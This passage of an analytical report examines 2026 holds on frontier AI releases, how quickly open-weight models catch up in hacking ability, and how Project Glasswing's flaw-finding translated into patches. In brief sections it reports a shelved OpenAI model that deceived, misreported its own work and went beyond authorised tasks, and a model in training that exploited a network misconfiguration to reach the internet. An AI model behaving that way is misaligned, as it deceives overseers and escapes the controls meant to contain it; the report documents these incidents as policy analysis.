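Vesti.bg gives no date or test result that would end any of the three restrictions. It mentions reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos, which according to Tech Trenches happened on the day of the announcement. Neither account mentions theft of the model's weights, which would have been much more serious.

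The hold was probably shorter than the four months Amodei counts, from February to June, and may have lasted closer to two. Anthropic did not announce the restricted version until April, and some of the time before that must have been spent on testing that any new model would need.

The hold ended in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the general public and lifted some of its safeguards for Mythos 5. Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's capabilities without giving everyone the dangerous ones.

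### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was available to the public for only a few days. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic switched the models off for all users, presumably because it had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones.

Officials had been worried since the spring, when Anthropic warned that hackers could use Mythos as a weapon. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, blamed Amodei for the alarm. According to Sacks, Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks accepted that the warning had some truth in it.

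Many security experts thought the order had no factual basis. The most prominent was Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works at Stanford University and Corridor, an AI security company. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the facts supported the government's action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's cloud computing, and had found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

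If Stamos is right, restricting Fable did very little to prevent misuse, because an attacker could have quickly switched to another model. His claim to speak for nearly the whole industry is harder to assess, since he offered no survey. His review also concerned Fable, the version with more safeguards, whereas the order covered Mythos 5 as well. Officials could have had good reason to worry about Mythos 5 even if their reason for including Fable was poor.

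The Los Angeles Times article quotes no technical finding from the government in reply, but it describes a long quarrel between the two sides. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company objected to some military uses of AI, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. This history gives some grounds for suspecting a political motive but doesn't prove one, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI for a similar restriction.

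On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models, because they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public. This explanation does not address Stamos's complaint, which was about Fable.

TechCentral reported that Axios expected the government to lift its limits on Fable within about a week of 27 June. Fable did return, and Anthropic had reached version 5.2 by 9 November. The June reports mention no condition that Anthropic could have met to have either model restored. The company had to negotiate until the government decided it was satisfied.

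### GPT-5.6 Sol

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The most advanced version, GPT-5.6 Sol, went to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose his customers.

OpenAI's own rules did not require the hold. The company said that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross its risk threshold. But it also said that Sol might pose unforeseen dangers, especially if someone combined it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. The other stated reason was the government's request, which seems to have been decisive.

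OpenAI promised only that the model would be more broadly available "in the coming weeks", and said that it would meanwhile work with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. It opened the model to the public on 9 July, after 13 days, as promised. The promise was easy to keep because it did not depend on what anyone learned during the hold. The hold could have ended on the same day even if the 20 customers had found nothing or had hardly used the model.

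### GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities

After confirming on 1 September that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI released the model but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported at the time. Ordinary customers could use Astra for nearly everything else.

The condition for public release is the general requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that safeguards be sufficient. This leaves open whether OpenAI will ever release the full capability to the public or keep blocking it. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for cybersecurity agents, according to its *Safety* news page.

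A Critical rating no longer keeps models off the market. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

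OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests, then sold both models to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, as its framework allows. But the block on dangerous requests now looks more like a standing restriction than a hold, because OpenAI has set no clear end to it.

### A shelved model and an interrupted training run

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it had dropped the plan because of the model's behaviour. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised, without checking with them first.

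Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted to play by the rules* reported that the model had improved in other ways. It wrote better, needed less help with complex jobs and was less likely to give up. These strengths may be connected to its faults, since a model that keeps going when a task gets hard has more chances to do something nobody asked for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off of this kind and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Press accounts of the interview give no score that the model missed or that a successor would need to reach.

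GPT-6.1 Astra never met the condition. OpenAI said it hoped to reuse the underlying base model, and 50 days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. Shelving a nearly finished product is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the replacement behaves better, because OpenAI chooses and grades the tests used to show that.

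OpenAI was also holding back its own training at the time, though it described the two cases as separate. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the company's network settings to get limited internet access, and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This was its second pause in two months, after the two-week one in August.

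In the September pause, the link between the problem and the remedy was unusually clear. A model had got onto the internet, and OpenAI cut off its models' internet access before restarting training. It also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Bloomberg wrote on 17 November that training had "only recently resumed", which fits poorly with an 11-day pause in September, so some of the work may have stayed suspended for longer.

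### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it would withhold it from the public for now, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The first users were members of its Fairwind programme, a group of governments and other trusted partners working on cybersecurity defence. Google vetted each organisation, limited access to approved teams, and forbade partners to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

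Google set no date for a public release, but said it would widen access once it was convinced that Argon was sufficiently robust, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. On 13 October, after 13 days, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was giving access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers who paid at least $20 a month. Users of the free service still had to wait.

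Google ended this hold because it judged the model "sufficiently robust", but nobody outside the company could confirm that because the term has no public definition. The hold also resembled an ordinary commercial launch in that Google had said from the start that paying customers would get access next, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* observed. Google probably excluded free users more for money than for safety, since a hacker can afford $20.

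### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three restrictions on Anthropic's models, which some press reports ran together:

- *Training.* Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.
- *Public release.* Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The pause lasts until they improve, and has no date attached.
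- *Internal use.* Anthropic delayed the full deployment of one frontier model among its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei accurately on the classifiers and internal use, but describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release of the latest model. Anthropic will begin training its next model in January at the earliest, and customers will not see that model until long afterwards. Johnson's description could easily lead readers to conclude that a finished model will go on sale in January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) distinguish between the measures.

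The pause in releases is the vaguer of the two main measures. When Amodei announces it, he names no models and says only that it began "recently". Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either started after that or applies to other models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. Customers therefore cannot tell which products the pause has delayed, or by how much.

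The training delay is hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's documents are the only source for the plan and the change to it, and Anthropic alone will decide when the security and alignment work is good enough.

The best evidence that the delay is real comes from the same blog. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had decided to postpone pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it in his essay.

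The prospectus does not show how long the delay really is. A company might set an ambitious date for a training run, miss it for ordinary engineering reasons and describe part of the delay as caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but an outsider could not rule it out without seeing the original schedule and the reasons for changing it.

Independent evaluators could in principle check both. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, a period that probably included the decision to delay. But METR's subsequent report was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have received less access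 than promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The work done during the delay is equally hard to verify. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more. These are substantial commitments if accurate, but an outsider can't tell how many of the 18,000 issues were serious.

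Tech Trenches is also suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have tended to appear close to a product launch or a fundraising event, but it admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, as WPXI reported, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. In any case, a company can profit from announcing a delay that it had good reasons to make.

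### Which holds ended because their conditions were met

During 2026, developers became more willing to state a condition for release. No such condition appears in reports on the April restrictions or the 12 June order, and OpenAI gave only a rough timetable for GPT-5.6 Sol. From August, nearly every hold had at least a general condition, such as better classifiers or a sufficiently robust model. None of these conditions included a published score or an outside judge.

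The two interruptions to OpenAI's training are the best examples of holds that ended because someone had done the necessary work, though OpenAI decided for itself that the work was sufficient. Google says its hold on Argon also ended when its stated condition was met. OpenAI released GPT-2 after considering the factors it had listed, including whether others had already copied the model. The hold on Mythos Preview may have ended because Fable's safeguards were ready, but Anthropic is not known to have made that a condition beforehand.

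| What was held back | From whom | Stated reason | Public release condition | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model (2019) | The public | False news, impersonation, spam | Review after six months; a list of factors, with no threshold | Almost nine months | OpenAI released it, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| First Claude (2022) | The public | Possible harm; fear of starting a race | None; the hold was private | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic released it after ChatGPT appeared |
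| Claude Mythos Preview | All but vetted organisations | Hacking | None reported | Two to four months | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind | All but vetted customers | Managing risk | None reported | From April; end not reported | Not reported |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals under the order; everyone in practice | National security | None reported | Two weeks for Mythos 5; longer for Fable 5 | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5; Fable returned later |
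| GPT-5.6 Sol | All but about 20 approved customers | Government request; uncertain risks | Wider access in "coming weeks" | 13 days | OpenAI released it on 9 July |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment (August) | OpenAI itself | Weak controls on research | Stronger environment and monitoring | Two weeks | OpenAI resumed training |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities | All but a small group of testers | Critical cyber rating | Risks "sufficiently" minimised | Since September | No general release reported; later models have tighter filters |
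| Training of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | OpenAI itself | A model reached the internet | Additional safeguards | 11 days | OpenAI resumed training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The public | Deception; exceeding its instructions | OpenAI's safety bar, with no published score | Permanent | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Gemini 4 Argon | All but vetted partners | Safety concerns | Google convinced that it is robust | 13 days | Google opened it to paying users |
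| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic itself | Security of weights; alignment | Satisfactory progress by January | At least six weeks | Continuing |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | The public | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Better classifiers | No date given | Continuing when announced |

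## How long a hold lasts before others catch up

A hold protects people only until someone else offers the same capability without the same restrictions. The catch-up time is the number of months between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it appears in a model the holder does not control. In measurements from 2026, the catch-up time for hacking was mostly four to seven months when the later model was one anyone can download. A rival company's closed model can have the capability much sooner.

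### How a held capability appears elsewhere

A company that holds a capability back can guard its weights and limit how much rivals learn from its model's answers, but it has far less influence over rivals who develop the capability themselves. Leading developers use similar methods, so they tend to reach the same abilities at about the same time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and 16 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated network attacks that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. A holder can keep its methods secret, but that does little to stop a rival with its own researchers. A government can do more by limiting the rival's access to chips.

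If the rival also restricts its model, the public remains protected. That protection largely ends when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, and the holder can only withhold its own weights. Some rivals briefly delay publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

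As training gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to develop the capability. Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which developers use the best models to make training more efficient, so progress at the frontier makes older capabilities cheaper to copy. A holder that restricts even internal use of its model may slow this slightly, but it can't stop others from finding better algorithms.

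A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, who tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, suspected Z.ai of doing this. The holder can make distillation harder by vetting customers, limiting their requests and closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is much worse at writing attack programs than the leading American models. One plausible reason is that American companies block many requests for such programs, leaving few answers to copy. If so, withholding a single capability can delay its spread even when the rest of the model is on sale.

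Theft of the weights can reduce the catch-up time to almost nothing. The holder can make theft harder, but may not know about a successful theft if the thief keeps quiet, and would then continue a hold that no longer protects anyone from that thief. A stolen capability does not necessarily become widely available. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep the model to itself, though a criminal might sell copies.

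### How researchers measure the lag

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, had put the lag at three months in October 2025.

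In the data behind the newer estimate, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. A single comparison like this is uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6's true score, about 148 to 159, is wider than the 8-point gap being measured. An average over several models is more reliable.

For hacking, the most detailed study is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. It also had them attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to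 complete it.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

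Amodei gave a longer figure in November. According to WPXI, he wrote that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is "rarely more than" six to twelve months. This is an executive's judgement, and he used it to argue that Anthropic's six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice. It doesn't contradict the shorter figures from Epoch and AISI, because they estimated typical leads and "rarely more than" describes the largest usual lead. If his figure is right, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models.

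### Why the lag differs between dangers

How far open-weight models trail closed ones overall is a poor guide to how far they trail in any particular dangerous capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind closed models overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than overall. It puts the overall lag at four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

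| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
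| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

These estimates cover different models and tests, so they may not conflict. They do show that a policymaker can't apply the figure for one ability to another. AISI says its results support no conclusions about abilities other than hacking, so they provide no estimate for biological weapons.

The differences arise partly because developers choose which skills to train. Axios reported that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked. A biology experiment may take weeks, so rivals might need longer to catch up in biology, though they might also find a way around slow experiments.

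Progress also comes in jumps. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. They were less sure that the model had made much practical difference to finding flaws. An average lag measured during steadier progress is little help in predicting how soon others will match a jump of that size. AISI gives the same warning about its own estimate, which covers open-weight models that had not yet reached the level of Mythos Preview.

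### How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview sooner in some respects than in others. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Only closed models had completed it before.

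But Kimi K3 was still far behind. On average it reached step 17 of the attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A separate test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The most serious result an attacker can achieve is to run code of their choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it for about 20 flaws.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's successor. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, concluded that it had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". If Z.ai published the weights on schedule, around 28 August, the catch-up time was 143 days, or nearly five months. Counted from February, when Amodei says Anthropic began holding Mythos Preview back, it was six to seven months.

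However, Lambert's conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Barry's estimate also casts doubt on whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up. If he counts back six to seven months from the model's launch in August, it was only as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long others take to catch up at finding flaws, but it is probably too short for exploiting them.

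By either count, Anthropic ended its hold on Mythos Preview in June, before any open-weight model had clearly caught up. The catch-up matters more for the restrictions that companies still place on their best hacking models. These restrictions now mainly protect against whatever those models can do that GLM-5.3 cannot.

### Falling prices and better algorithms

Training costs limit how many organisations can build a model, but once a model is published, the cost of running it limits who can use it. Estimates of how fast training costs fall vary widely. Kembery describes a study of image-recognition programs in which the computation needed to reach a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, he gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months.

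If training a model costs $100 million today and hardware prices stay the same, matching it in two years would cost about $28 million at the slow end of that interval and $4 million at the fast end. The projection that costs fall a thousandfold in five years implies about $6 million. These estimates all date from 2024 or earlier, and progress may have sped up or slowed since.

This uncertainty hardly matters for a short hold. At the central rate, the computation needed to train the model falls by only 28 per cent in four months, which is unlikely to let many new competitors afford it. Over two years, the decline could make training affordable for many more companies and perhaps some criminal groups.

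Once somebody publishes a model's weights, an attacker only has to pay to run the model. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the four. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, ran a similar comparison of newer models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives for $2 to $3 an attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent for $17 to $46.

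Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. A Security, an Israeli company, tested several models on web applications it had built for the test, so no model could have trained on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, but GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. Both found at least as many flaws per run as the closed models tested. The test did not include Anthropic's models or GPT-6 Astra.

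Price matters most to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets, since even a petty criminal can afford one $85 attempt. Hardware matters too, because an attacker who rents computers from a cloud company risks being noticed. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year, so an attacker who can wait that long may not need a cloud company.

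### When a rival may release first

The calculation in the case for holding did not include rivals. Suppose that each month of a hold gives up one unit of benefit from the model, and that the defensive work done in that month prevents harm worth 1.5 units. Once a rival releases a comparable model to everyone, attackers can use that one, so the hold stops preventing harm, but the holder still loses one unit a month until it ends the hold.

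| Length of hold | Rival releases after two months | Rival releases after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Four months | 3 − 4 = −1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Four months, or until a rival releases | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

A four-month hold gains 2 if the rival takes four months to catch up but loses 1 if the rival takes two. If these cases are equally likely, a fixed four-month hold gains 0.5 on average, and a fixed two-month hold gains 1. The best policy is to plan for four months and stop early if the rival releases, which gains 1.5 on average.

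Stopping early works only if the holder notices that others have caught up. Noticing is easy when a company publishes a model and much harder when someone has stolen one. A holder that can't tell whether others have caught up should continue for another month only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the hold is still protecting people, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

The example overstates how much a rival's release usually reduces the value of a hold. A rival's model may be weaker or more expensive to run, in which case the hold keeps some of its value. The saving of 1.5 may also be too high. Lambert argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been more or less fine, though with more security incidents. He pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If he is right, a month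 of holding might do more harm than good, even if no rival was close to catching up.

But the quiet after GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence of what would have happened in April, because by the time Z.ai published the model, defenders had been repairing software with the help of restricted models for more than four months. After companies disclosed a wave of serious flaws in October, Lambert still largely agreed with his earlier argument but wrote that he was nervous about it.

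### Early warning

An early forecast can lengthen the adaptation buffer as much as a delay can. Suppose a capability appears in a restricted model in April and in an open-weight model in August. Defenders who learn of it in April have four months to prepare. If tests of earlier models had given a clear warning in January, they would have seven. Persuading the open-weight developer to wait until November would also give them seven months, but everyone who wanted that model would lose three months of its benefits.

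For some kinds of work, a month of warning is less useful than a month of holding, because defenders can't search for flaws with a model that doesn't exist yet. But they can use the warning to find out which machines they own, test their backups, hire staff and arrange to receive the model as soon as it is ready. Hospitals and local governments have to do much of this anyway, and it is often what takes them longest.

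Forecasts can also predict a capability months too late. Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability arrived about seven months earlier than the trend implied. Forecasts of how soon others will catch up can be just as wrong. In June 2026, Z.ai's leadership was aiming for "Mythos-class" models within six to nine months, according to LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model*. If GLM-5.3 belongs in that class, Z.ai needed only about two months, and a defender who had planned for December would have been unprepared in August.

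### Why a frontier target can be held for longer

By the time an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the best closed models have usually improved again. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack and given no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the open-weight GLM-5.3 had beaten on CyberGym in August, failed every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

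AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The result still suggests that Astra has abilities GPT-5.6 Sol lacks, though it does not show that Astra could break into any well-run company. A government that wanted to restrict the most advanced hacking models could move its restriction from Sol to Astra, and later to Astra's successor, without having to stop anyone from matching Sol.

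Such a policy can last as long as only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models. A restriction on a fixed ability lacks this advantage because the price of that ability can fall quickly, as the same test illustrates. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break into Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than eleven weeks later, needed 15.4 hours and $168. The price of that attack fell by about 60 per cent between two versions of one company's model.

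A frontier restriction still has to cover every company at the frontier, and if Amodei is right, the American ones are only a few months apart. It also doesn't protect a hospital from an attack that uses last year's model. Toner thinks defenders could use the newest models to stop attacks that use older ones, to some extent in some cases, but a defender has to install the newer protection before it helps.

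### What four months or two years would mean for each position

If others are four months behind, supporters of holding should plan only work that can be finished in that time, such as repairing the most widely used software. They should not justify the hold by promising new legislation or secure hospitals, because neither is likely to be ready, and they should be prepared to end it sooner if a comparable model appears. If others are two years behind, the plan could reasonably include securing hospitals and power companies and introducing some new rules. Supporters should still end the hold once another month would do more harm than it prevents, which may happen long before the two years are over.

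A four-month lag supports the harm reducers' view that most preparation has to happen before a capability appears or after it has spread. A hold can still be worthwhile, as the four-month hold in the example was when the rival took four months. A two-year lag should make harm reducers more willing to accept restrictions, as Toner already is for delays of about that length, though they would still object to permanent restriction.

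If the lag is four months, prohibitionists should conclude that one company's pause gains very little time for alignment research. They need an agreement that binds every close competitor, and a short lag makes this harder because more organisations are near the frontier and each has a better chance of overtaking the others by cheating. They can reply that the lag is short partly because companies may currently publish weights and improve algorithms freely, which a ban would change. A two-year lag would give the leading countries time to negotiate before others reached the same level. That is still far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last, so prohibitionists should spend the two years securing an agreement and not count on finishing the research.

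## Whether defences and norms develop while a capability is held

A lead of four to seven months helps only if people use it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

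### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that they verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because only 33 organisations supplied figures. That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most flaws were also the most likely to supply figures.

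Repairs came much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws, a total that includes about 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans. That is about seven patches per hundred flaws, although one patch can fix several flaws.

The speed of repair depended heavily on who was responsible for the code. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it had found with Mythos Preview in one version of its browser, compared with 22 found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla employs a security team, controls the code and can update most users' browsers automatically.

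Much of the internet also relies on open-source software maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard. Most of the May figures below are preserved in a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a security project, and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
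|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a patch tripled. Some of the unpatched reports don't need one. Maintainers sometimes decide that a real bug is not worth fixing, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so those may include false alarms. Most of the patches probably arrived after June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. These later patches were still useful because Fable's safeguards kept the attack capabilities from ordinary customers.

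VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the numbers differ because 217 includes only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of flaws removed.

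VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicate entries, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Neither count of fixes includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products out of public view.

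VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. A few months before Glasswing, open-source projects knew AI-generated bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop", according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The reports have improved, but somebody still has to check them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent 45 to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By early November curl had published 34 of them. By VulnCheck's count, it had rejected 19 of those as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the total.

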